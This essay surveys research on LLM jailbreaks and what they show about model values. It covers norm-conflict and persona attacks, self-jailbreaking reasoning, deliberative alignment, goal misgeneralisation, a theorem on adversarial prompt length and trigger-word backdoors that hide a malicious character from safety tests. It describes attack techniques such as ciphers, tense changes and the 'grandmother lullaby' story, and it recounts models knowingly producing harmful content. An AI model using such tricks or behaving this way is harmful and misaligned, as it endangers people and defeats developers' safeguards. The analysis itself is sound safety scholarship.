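- judge how relevant and how strong each norm is in the case at hand, given how immediate, severe and widespread the consequences could be;
- resolve the conflict on principle, by explicitly weighing the considerations;
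- act on the result.

Norm-conflict attacks can succeed even against reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and seem best placed to resolve such conflicts. Millière tried several of these attacks on DeepSeek R1. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that there might be a safety concern, then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case, it refused in its final answer but had already set out the forbidden information in its reasoning, where the user could read it.

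He also devised an attack that asks the model to consider in its reply whether the request is permissible. R1 first concluded that it should refuse, then wrote out the forbidden text sentence by sentence to assess it, and finally refused. R1 reached the right conclusion twice, so it is hard to describe this as weighing the norms badly. It seems not to have counted writing the text for assessment as providing it, much as the publisher's chatbot may not count an answer key as revealing the ending. These few demonstrations, on a model from early 2025, show that such failures happen but not how often.

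*Self-Jailbreaking*, by Yong and Bach, measures how often models invent excuses to comply with harmful requests. They tested open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters on 313 such requests. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before training on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards. Usually, between a fifth and three-fifths of these later harmful answers came after the model had reasoned its way out of refusing. In more than 85% of those cases, its reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful.

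Someone deliberating well might ask whether the user has a good reason, but these models made one up and relied on it. Yong and Bach followed one such piece of reasoning sentence by sentence and found that as the excuses accumulated, the model's internal signal of harm weakened and its tendency to comply grew. When they strengthened the signal again after an excuse, the model went back to refusing. This suggests that the excuses made the harm seem smaller before the model could weigh it against helpfulness, so the model hadn't judged helpfulness to be more important than avoiding harm.

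Adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of the harmful requests. A defender of the blocked-value reading could argue that so few examples must have restored something the model still had, but a small amount of data may also be enough to install a habit. Qi and colleagues, for example, got large effects from 256 examples by changing how replies continue.

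### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more ambitious attempt to make models reason about safety. Earlier methods used the developer's written policies to help produce training labels, but didn't show the model the policies. OpenAI had a reasoning model answer prompts with the relevant policy in view, then removed the policy and trained the model on the reasoning and the answers. The model learned to recall the policy and reason from it without having it in the prompt. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policies. In the main example, OpenAI's o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses.

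OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model couldn't achieve both just by refusing more. Millière considers the method promising but says it hasn't solved the problem. o1 still failed 28% of the time against the most effective techniques in a standard benchmark, and attackers in a public contest succeeded slightly more often against it than against GPT-4o.

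The skill o1 shows in the cipher example is also narrower than the one Ross had in mind. o1 checks whether the policy allows the request, and whoever wrote the policy has already done most of the weighing. Where the rules are clear, this may be all that safety requires.

Research from OpenAI suggests that longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks most when it has a definite rule to apply, and least when it must judge how far a rule reaches, as it must when norms conflict. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks. On tasks with unambiguous rules, such as doing a sum while ignoring planted instructions, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. It did not reliably do so on harmful requests, because the attackers found wordings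 for which answering was not clearly a violation. Human judges often disagreed about these cases too, so some of the answers counted as successful attacks may not have been mistakes.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Later studies found further conditions on the benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also gain from longer reasoning, but become less robust if their reasoning steps are exposed, as happened when R1 worked through forbidden information in view of the user. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read images and found that extra reasoning mainly helped those that already had some resistance, so a model that can't follow its instructions on a strange input gains little from thinking about them for longer.

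*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most resisted much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or social conformity, which have little to do with the merits of the user's request.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against treating written reasoning as deliberation. The study tested four open reasoning models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95, where chance is 0.5. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

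An early decision can still be a good one, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge, because some requests are clear enough to settle at once and a model might weigh the norms while it reads the prompt. But when they compared each model's answers with reasoning on and off, between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same result. Reasoning made three models more willing to answer overall and one more willing to refuse. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Good deliberation should have made the models better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

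The reasoning often looked more thoughtful than it was. In 15% to 34% of cases it switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. So the model may have already made its choice before it wrote some of the excuses in *Self-Jailbreaking*. The other switches nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so these models may sometimes really deliberate, though not often. Ri and colleagues also tested nine defences meant to encourage deliberation. Most either failed to reduce harmful answers or did so only by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger and may make better use of their reasoning.

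Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found what looks more like a performance failure. They trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones, then sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests that a model had answered harmfully on a single try, more than half of the eight replies were safe. The unsafe replies also had internal states closer to those of the model before this training. When they picked the reply least like the earlier model's, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. An older mechanism seems to have interfered with a newer one that usually worked. But a disposition that fails this often by chance is not very firm, and an attacker can also make the same request several times.

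### Two objections to Millière

If researchers could block harmful behaviour from inside the model, deliberation might be unnecessary. Millière replies that attackers can bypass existing internal defences, which also make models refuse many more harmless requests. He adds that these defences depend on recognising typical patterns of harmful content, which competing norms can obscure. Zhao's team and *HARC* weaken this last point, since both found attacks by persuasion or persona that left a model's internal signal of harm largely intact.

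Newer defences also do better than he expected. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a method that trains a model to have the same internal states whether a request is plain or wrapped in an attack. An automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 88% to 100% of the time against five undefended models, but only 0% to 33% of the time when they had the defence. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't resolve the worry about harmless requests.

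Such a defence could make a model worse at weighing norms. It teaches the model to disregard the context of a request, which is sometimes a good reason to grant it. A chatbot trained this way might resist every reader who pleads, but also refuse one who has a good reason to ask, such as a missing last page. Its high resistance to jailbreaks would then be poor evidence that it had any judgement.

The other objection is that some attacks involve no conflict of norms. Millière agrees, but says these are generally easier to stop because, for example, a separate classifier can detect a meaningless string of characters. That is a reasonable point about security, but a classifier's success doesn't explain why the model complied. Qi and colleagues explain this without mentioning norms, saying that attackers usually optimise such strings to make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

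Some attacks that don't depend on conflicting norms are also hard to stop. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) examines attacks that present harmful aims as steps in a reasoning task. Two of these attacks succeeded every time against unprotected reasoning models. A set of outside checks reduced the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini to 15% or less, partly by separating the user's real task from untrusted material. Conflicting norms therefore explain an important group of jailbreaks, but not all jailbreaks.

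### Bad judgement or no concern

A model that can't weigh one norm against another lacks a skill, but it may still have each of the norms. A new receptionist at a clinic might care about both patients' privacy and comforting worried relatives, but give out a diagnosis to whichever relative sounds most upset. We would say the receptionist has poor judgement, but we wouldn't conclude that privacy means nothing to them if they also lock the files away and lower their voice when someone is nearby.

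The missing-value reading doesn't follow from Millière's argument, even if every premise is true. The blocked-value reading doesn't follow either, because a model with no norm against harm would also comply when the wording favoured helpfulness. The choice between the readings depends on whether the norm against harm has any influence when helpfulness outweighs it. The R1 examples count against such influence, since the model mentioned safety but its answers hardly changed. Kwon's milder test with supplied opening words counts slightly in favour of it, because the model refused more often when its internal signal of harm was stronger.

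Other work suggests that wording alone does not determine which norm a model follows. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews studies in which models showed structured priorities when values conflicted, although those priorities shifted when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that R1 followed both safety and behavioural rules more often than a small model without R1's reasoning training, but newer leading models still had trouble satisfying both sets of rules. These results look more like evidence of weak or unsteady values than of no values.

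However, if wording alone determines how much weight a model gives a norm, it is doubtful that the model treats harm as a reason. The receptionist is at least responding to real distress. A model that grants any request containing the word "urgent" may be responding only to the word, and its refusals may likewise be responses only to words that sound dangerous. One way to test this is to keep the plea the same while making the request gradually more dangerous. If the model starts to refuse as the danger grows, and still refuses when the alarming words are removed, it gives harm some weight, though perhaps too little.

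## The argument that the rule was never learned, and the reply that the model was deceived

A model that responds mainly to the wording of a request may have learned a different rule from the one its developers meant to teach. Researchers have studied this mistake in game-playing systems, where it is easier to see. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, applies this research to jailbreaks and concludes that models never learned the rule against helping people cause harm.

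### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It earned a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level, but it missed the coin and continued to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had required the same behaviour in training, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

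Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses its title term for cases where a system in a new situation could still do what its designers intended, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also did well in training. The paper counts a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns to follow an expert partner. When paired with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it follows just as skilfully and keeps losing points. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. They call this a failure of capability because the agent no longer seemed to be pursuing any goal.

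This resembles the contrast between competence and performance, except that here, still having the ability counts against the system. A muddled sentence from someone who knows English grammar can be excused as a slip, but an agent that could easily reach the coin and runs past it seems to have a different goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a practical reason to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Making a system more capable should reduce failures of capability, but it can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently.

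Safety researchers also distinguish outer misalignment, in which the training signal was wrong, from inner misalignment, in which the signal was right but the system learned something that doesn't match it. If the publisher's raters had rewarded the chatbot for giving away endings, its spoilers would be a case of outer misalignment. If they had always marked spoilers down and the chatbot had still learned only to decline direct questions, the misalignment would be inner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once.

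### A simple rule and many cheap tricks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* considers only requests that nobody could think harmless, such as help with hacking a hospital. The rule against helping with foreseeable serious harm is simple and appears throughout human writing, and no rater would have marked a recipe for a nerve agent as a good answer. Developers have reinforced the rule for years and have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right. Models also seem able to recognize such requests as bad, even while answering them. Yet models have answered such requests when they were put into a rare language, the past tense or an unusual file format, and whenever developers blocked one trick, attackers found another. The post concludes that models learned "narrow proxies" for the rule, which produce refusals only on requests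 like those in training.

A model might break a rule because the rule was subtle, because raters had rewarded breaking it, or because nobody had tried hard to teach it. Each premise counts against one of these explanations, none of which seems to apply. According to a footnote, the suggestion that jailbreaks only show a lack of robustness to hostile inputs doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

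The post argues against a view called alignment by default, which holds that capable systems will pick up human values fairly easily because those values appear throughout their training data. Wentworth (2020) gave an early version of this view in *Alignment By Default*. A system trained to predict the world needs concepts that summarise a lot of detail, such as "tree", and Wentworth thinks it may form a simple internal representation of human values in the same way. Training on human feedback could then make the system use that representation, because that would be an easy way to score well. Wentworth put the chance of the first step at about 70%, the second at 10–20%, and the whole path at about 10%.

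Jailbreaks are evidence mainly against the second step. Measurements inside models suggest that they often represent harm while they comply, so they lack a reliable connection between that representation and their behavior. This is a problem for anyone who expected the connection to form easily, but Wentworth did not expect that.

The post also names Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as a source of this optimism. But Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is optimistic for a different reason: fairly simple additions to training have made models behave much better in automated audits. Leike adds that it would also be easy to train an evil version of Claude, so the argument doesn't depend on models developing good values on their own. The view the post criticizes is closer to that of Garriga-Alonso, who thinks, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, that models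 learn what is good and bad before post-training, which then quickly pushes them towards the good. Garriga-Alonso says jailbreaks confuse a model about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness but "don't turn it evil".

### How far the argument reaches

The premise that the training signal was clear is not always true. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a shop. They suspected goal misgeneralisation, because the model had probably trained mostly on innocent questions, for which giving an informative answer was a good goal. But they list it only as a possible example, because OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the raters may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some did and some didn't.

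Developers have presumably given models a clearer training signal about plain harmful requests since then. The signal about a harmful request inside a story is harder to judge, since raters also reward models for telling good stories and staying in character. If the training data contained few cases where refusing harmful requests conflicted with storytelling, the data was incomplete rather than wrong, as goal misgeneralisation requires. The post's diagnosis could then be right, but the intended rule would have been harder to learn than its short wording suggests.

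A second difficulty is that the post describes inner misalignment as a model's "pursuing a different objective internally", while Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition. Theirs requires only that the behaviour can be described as pursuing another goal, and they say explicitly that the system need not represent a goal or desire anything. A jailbroken model may well meet this weaker definition, since Zhu and colleagues found that strong models keep most of their abilities under attack. That would show that the model did not reliably follow the intended rule, but not that a rival objective was guiding it or that it gave the rule no weight.

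Goal misgeneralisation also doesn't strictly predict jailbreaks, although the post suggests it does. Shah and colleagues note that we can infer from the idea only that training could produce either the intended goal or an unintended one, not which to expect. The idea does suggest a useful test. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin less often when the researchers moved it more often during training. If models learned a narrow stand-in for the rule, training on a few kinds of disguise should help mostly with those kinds, while much more varied training should bring the model closer to the rule. The long history of patches and new attacks fits the first half of this prediction. The second half is harder to check, because developers have to guess in advance which kinds of variety will matter. Two leading models had withstood FAR.AI's testing by late 2026, although this may be largely due to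 their filters.

Some optimists see jailbreaks as a form of control rather than a failure of it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that a jailbreak is a way of controlling an AI, since a person has to carry it out. Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Marks argued that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the input, and a little hostile pressure was enough to get some, so the developer had failed at alignment and the attacker had succeeded. If so, the stand-in that models learned may be something like "do what the prompt asks unless it resembles what raters marked down". A model that follows this rule obeys whoever is typing, which is different from both hostility to people and care for them.

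### The boy who thought it was a game

In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy named Ender destroys an alien planet during what he believes is a simulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post used the story to argue that someone can have morals and still be fooled into doing something terrible. Another commenter replied that we would call a person unethical if someone talked them into a murder they knew was very bad, without using threats or rewards. Ender didn't know what he was doing, but according to the post, a jailbroken model does.

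Both commenters seem right about their own examples. Ender's belief was false, and if it had been true, he would have done nothing wrong. The murderer has no such belief. Whether a jailbroken model resembles Ender therefore depends on the attack.

Another commenter described an attack that does resemble his case. The user claims to be mourning a grandmother who used to recite some dangerous instructions as a lullaby, and asks to hear them again. If the story were true, the user would already know the instructions, so repeating them would do no further harm and might be a comfort. The commenter argues that the model makes a reasonable moral decision based on a lie, so it is "a sucker" but has not "morally lost its way". The commenter adds that attackers would not need such stories, and the stories would not work, unless the model had absorbed a moral system that people can recognise.

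This is a good argument if the story works by giving the model a reason. But the story might instead work by changing the tone of the conversation, so that a tender reply becomes more likely than a refusal. The same commenter gives some evidence for this, observing that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. A paraphrase gives the same reason in different words, so if the jailbreak worked mainly because of the reason, the paraphrase should succeed about as often as the original.

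The example of the publisher's chatbot shows how to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the chatbot names the murderer to a reader whose copy is missing its last page, but not to one who says only that the matter is urgent, and it does this however the requests are worded. Then it is responding to a reason, and a reader who lies about the missing page has deceived it. If it tells both readers, a pleading tone is probably enough to get the answer.

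Being deceived is also only a partial excuse when a lot is at stake. A pharmacist who hands over morphine because of an unlikely story has been tricked, but we would still ask why they didn't ring the doctor. A model usually can't check a user's story, but it can ask questions or offer comfort without the instructions. Millière observed that models will often say such a story is odd when someone asks them about it, so a model that answers without first questioning it may not give the possible harm much weight.

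If gullibility is the problem, jailbreaks should become rarer as models get better at spotting lies, and Garriga-Alonso expects them to. But research at FAR.AI found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, although they needed fewer examples when trained to resist attacks. Garriga-Alonso calls the result "basically a wash". Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models robust, which is easier to explain if some attacks exploit something other than gullibility.

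### Which attacks change what a model believes

The table sorts attacks by what they could lead a model to believe, and whether that belief would excuse the answer.

| Kind of attack | Possible effect on the model's beliefs | Whether this excuses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A false story that would justify helping | A mistaken belief about the user or the situation | Yes, if the model relies on the story and the answer would be right if the story were true |
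| A disguise, such as a cipher or computer code | The model doesn't notice the harm | Yes, until the model recognises the harm in its own reply |
| A role-play or a fictional test | A belief that nothing real is at stake | Seldom, since dangerous instructions work just as well outside the fiction |
| Examples of compliance, or supplied opening words | None about the world | No |
| An optimised string of characters | None about the world | No |

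Ender's excuse covers the first kind of attack and something like it covers the second. It might seem to cover fictional tests too, because Ender also thought he was in one. But a real simulation would have kept his actions from hurting anyone, while a chatbot's user can copy a working recipe out of a story. A model that knows this has little excuse. (Some people reply that the character in the story gave the answer and the assistant did not, which raises the separate question of whose values are on trial.)

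The murder example doesn't fit the last two kinds of attack very well either, because the person in it gives in to an argument. A meaningless string of characters contains no argument, so it neither deceives nor persuades the model. Its effect is more like that of a drug. These lapses are poor evidence of a bad moral judgement, because the model may not have made one. They do suggest that whatever normally produces refusals is easy to bypass.

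One commenter thought that most jailbreaks were gibberish. Another thought that human attackers mostly use stories and arguments that people can follow, while automated methods produce the gibberish. Collections of real jailbreaks could settle this. Whichever kind is more common, deceptive stories could show that moral reasons have some influence on a model, and the other attacks could show that this influence is easy to escape.

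### A theorem about prompts

If every language model must have some jailbreak, whatever its values, then finding one in a particular model would seem to reveal little about that model. People sometimes support the claim that every model must have one by citing a theorem proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023).

They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, *P₋*, and a well-behaved one, *P₊*:

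*P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊*

Here *α* is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Good training makes *α* small. The theorem assumes that *α* is greater than zero, and that the bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number *γ* after any prompt. It also assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. In text generated from the bad component, the log probability of each new sentence must on average be higher under *P₋* than under *P₊* by a fixed margin *β*.

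A prompt changes the balance between the components:

*odds of the bad component = (α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt))*

An attacker who writes text typical of the bad component makes the second factor grow with every sentence. The theorem says that some prompt will bring the average score of the model's next sentence below *γ + ε*, for any positive *ε* the attacker chooses, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

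*(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)*

The logarithm makes this bound surprisingly short. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a hundred million and *β* is 5, the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 150, so after four sentences the odds favour the bad component by roughly five to one. Making that component a hundred times rarer would add less than one sentence to the bound. When the researchers tried the method on Llama 2, using a copy trained to be disagreeable in place of the unknown bad component, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence.

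Wolf and colleagues also found signs that preference training makes the bad component rarer but easier to distinguish from the good one, which would partly undo the benefit. They leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem concerns an average score that approaches *γ*. It doesn't prove that an attacker can make a model do whatever they choose, because if *γ* is only −0.2, the model could still behave well 40% of the time. One commenter on the LessWrong post called the theorem "solid mathematical proof" that jailbreaking can't be fixed, and said that a long enough prompt could bring the probability of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to 1. The commenter withdrew the claim about probability after rereading the paper.

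The result also depends heavily on its assumptions. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but this doesn't guarantee that the model has a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a real model, so they used a trained copy. Their result applies to models with fixed parameters and no outside monitoring, and only to the next sentence. Another commenter pointed out that defence can still work when a harmful input exists, just as a password system is secure if the password is too hard to find.

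Millière reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a 2023 paper, he argues that jailbreaks are closely tied to in-context learning, so developers can't easily remove the weakness without also removing much of what makes models useful. His argument is about how current models work and isn't a proof, but it doesn't depend on splitting a model into two components.

### Whether an inevitable failure is evidence

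Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the first makes it more likely:

*new odds = old odds × P(jailbreak | no value) / P(jailbreak | value)*

If a model will have some jailbreak whether or not it has the value, the probability of a jailbreak is 1 in both cases, so finding one doesn't change the odds that the model lacks the value. Likewise, everyone dies eventually, so we can't infer from a man's death whether he looked after his health, although we might learn something from his age when he died.

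How a model fails does carry information. Under the theorem, the necessary prompt could be short or long, and an ordinary user might or might not be able to find it. A model that fails when someone changes the tense of a request differs from one that fails only after weeks of automated searching. The LessWrong post is therefore fairly safe from the objection, because it relies on how easy the tricks are and not just on their existence. It would be less safe if attacks became so difficult that only specialists could find them.

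A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion from inevitability, that no language model has values because all of them can be jailbroken. The writer Gavin Leech made nearly this argument against John David Pressman. Pressman had claimed in 2025 that current models basically solve the problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom posed in 2014, of how to give an artificial agent a value that it pursues as a final goal. Leech replied that the problem remains unsolved, because a hostile prompt can put any language model into an unaligned mode and a system for which this is possible has not internalised the values.

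The second premise is very demanding because it treats a single successful prompt as decisive, much as the simple conditional analysis of dispositions does. If the theorem's assumptions hold for every language model, every model would fail Leech's test before anyone tried to jailbreak it, and the test couldn't distinguish a careful model from a reckless one. Elsewhere Leech describes internalising a value as very reliably preferring it, which is easier to defend because something can be very reliable and still fail occasionally.

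Pressman answered that "generalize" would have been a better word than "internalize", and that "solved" was probably an overstatement. Pressman meant that we now have a usable description of human values inside a machine, which nobody previously knew how to get. Pressman compared this to describing the values of people one disagrees with, which requires understanding those values but not holding them. Pressman expected jailbreaks to fade gradually, as models' made-up facts have, and suspected that developers had not yet tried very hard to stop models from explaining how to make illegal drugs. If so, this weakens the LessWrong post's premise that developers had every incentive to succeed.

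Pressman's reworded claim no longer conflicts with the missing-value reading, since a model could predict perfectly what people would approve of without acting on that prediction. Leech concedes more than this claim requires by granting that safety-trained models prefer human values by default and behave as though they hold them. Leech calls this a "weak value preference".

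## Whether the assistant persona or the whole model is being judged

Leech argued that a hostile prompt can put any language model into an unaligned mode. In many role-play jailbreaks, that mode is a character. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot to play a pirate who loves giving away endings, then asks who the murderer is, and the pirate answers. A defender could say that the chatbot's usual polite assistant character still cares about avoiding spoilers, and that the pirate, not the assistant, gave away the ending. This defence follows fairly naturally from a common account of what language models are, even though it sounds like an excuse.

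### One model, many characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can produce a huge range of characters. Its training data includes novels, scripts, interviews and forum arguments, so it can predict how people of many kinds would talk. Given the start of a dialogue with a helpful assistant, it predicts what such an assistant would say next. Later turns in the conversation add to or overwrite the description of the character, which is how a user can get the model to play one its designers never intended.

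"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. If a player gives up, asks the model for its object and regenerates the answer several times, the model will sometimes name different objects, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never chose one. The paper suggests that a model likewise doesn't commit to one character but keeps open all those that fit the conversation so far.

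On this account, a jailbreak shows that the model can produce unpleasant characters, which is unsurprising given its training text. It doesn't expose a hidden self with its own aims, because there is no "true authentic voice" beneath the characters. The polite assistant is also just one of these characters, so we can't answer whether the model has a value until we say which character we mean, such as the assistant or the pirate.

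Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how much post-training changes their account. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it changes fairly little. They think post-training refines one character, the assistant, and makes it the default. They also think it is reasonable to talk about the assistant's goals and values, as we do with characters in a novel, even if it is risky to talk that way about the model that produces it.

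An attack displaces the assistant if it gets the model to enact a different character. Not every jailbreak does this. Marks and colleagues doubt that a meaningless string of text makes the model switch characters. They think it makes the model portray the assistant badly, much as a drunk novelist might make a character behave oddly.

### Locating the assistant inside a model

If the assistant is one character among many, a model's internal states should differ when it plays someone else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. Another model checked which of the 1,200 answers for each role were in character. The team then averaged the tested model's hidden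 states over the in-character answers to represent each role as a point in that model's internal space.

Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important dimension ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's ordinary answers lay close to the consultant end.

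Lu and colleagues then obtained the Assistant Axis, *a*, by subtracting the average hidden state for the other roles from the average for the default assistant, the same method researchers use to obtain a harm direction. The further a model's hidden states lie along *a*, the closer the model is to its usual character. Steering base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly out of characters already present in the base model.

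The axis measures how much a model resembles its default assistant, not how good it is. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Other directions may also work as well. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant.

### Moving the assistant and holding it in place

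Lu and colleagues tested the models on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question with an instruction to adopt a persona likely to answer it. The attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the persona, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions. Steering the models towards the assistant persona made harmful answers much less common, often without making the models refuse. For example, one model playing an extremist who wanted to disrupt businesses recommended boycotts.

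Models also moved away from the assistant persona when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but drifted during emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where it was before.

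In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and readily gave unethical advice. The user then asked for some ordinary explanations, and the model's internal state returned to the assistant's usual range. After that, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Nobody had reminded it of any rule, so this looks like what we would expect if the persona had been keeping the assistant's values from showing. But this is a single conversation, and the model still complied in the other half of the runs.

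The team also tried to hold the assistant in place, using a method they call activation capping. Whenever the reading along the axis falls below a chosen threshold *τ*, the method raises it to *τ* and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone:

*h ← h − a × min(h·a − τ, 0)*

Here *h* is the hidden state, and the formula treats *a* as having length 1. If the reading *h·a* is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and *h* does not change. Lu and colleagues set *τ* near the assistant's average reading and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

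This is good evidence that displacement helps cause these failures, since the cap leaves the attacker's prompt unchanged. But about 40% of the harmful answers remained. Either the axis captures only part of what makes the assistant behave well, or the assistant itself sometimes complies. Also, none of the three models was a leading one, and none reasoned before answering.

### Character as a hidden variable

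Training can change a model's character too. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such training alters the model's character, a hidden variable that affects how the model behaves in every context.

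In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. In some versions, the answers came from a malicious character, a flatterer or a confident fabricator. In another, they were simply wrong. The models trained on the malicious character became malicious on other subjects but kept nearly all their general knowledge. Those trained on wrong answers showed almost no malice, though they lost some knowledge. The contrast may not always be this sharp, because other researchers have produced broad misbehaviour by training on bad medical advice alone.

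Su and colleagues then trained models to show the bad character only after a trigger word. They used 500 examples with the trigger and a bad answer, and 500 with the same questions, no trigger and a good answer. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have found only the well-behaved character. With the trigger and a prompt that suited the bad character, they gave usable harmful help 44% to 95% of the time.

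Prompts of this kind needed no trigger if the model had learned the bad character unconditionally. They then succeeded 45% to 81% of the time, but almost never on the original models:

| Model | Malicious | Flattering | Fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, retrained | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, retrained | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The same prompt can therefore fail on one model and succeed on another because only the second has a suitable character to bring out. Successful attacks on the malicious models also coincided with higher readings along an internal direction for evil, although Su and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational. Because they put the malicious characters in these models themselves, the experiment can't show that ordinary models contain similar ones.

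### Does the assistant still disapprove?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against the idea that the assistant's values remain active behind the role, like those of an actor who plays a murderer but disapproves of murder. They had models choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict from the hidden states how strongly a model favoured each task. In Gemma-3-27B, steering along the direction they found could almost completely reverse the model's choices.

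They then applied the probe to Gemma as it processed answers that carried out harmful or harmless tasks. When Gemma acted as the assistant, the probe's scores were 4.52 points lower on average for harmful answers than for harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the scores were 1.15 points higher for harmful answers. A comparison probe that used only the conversation text showed a smaller gap under the evil persona but no reversal.

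*HARC* found that a persona attack left a model's harm signal in place. The two results are compatible, though they come from different models. A model playing a villain may still recognise that a request is harmful, but count the harm in the request's favour. If so, the role replaces the assistant's disapproval rather than hiding it. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stayed the same across personas, and found no clear sign of any.

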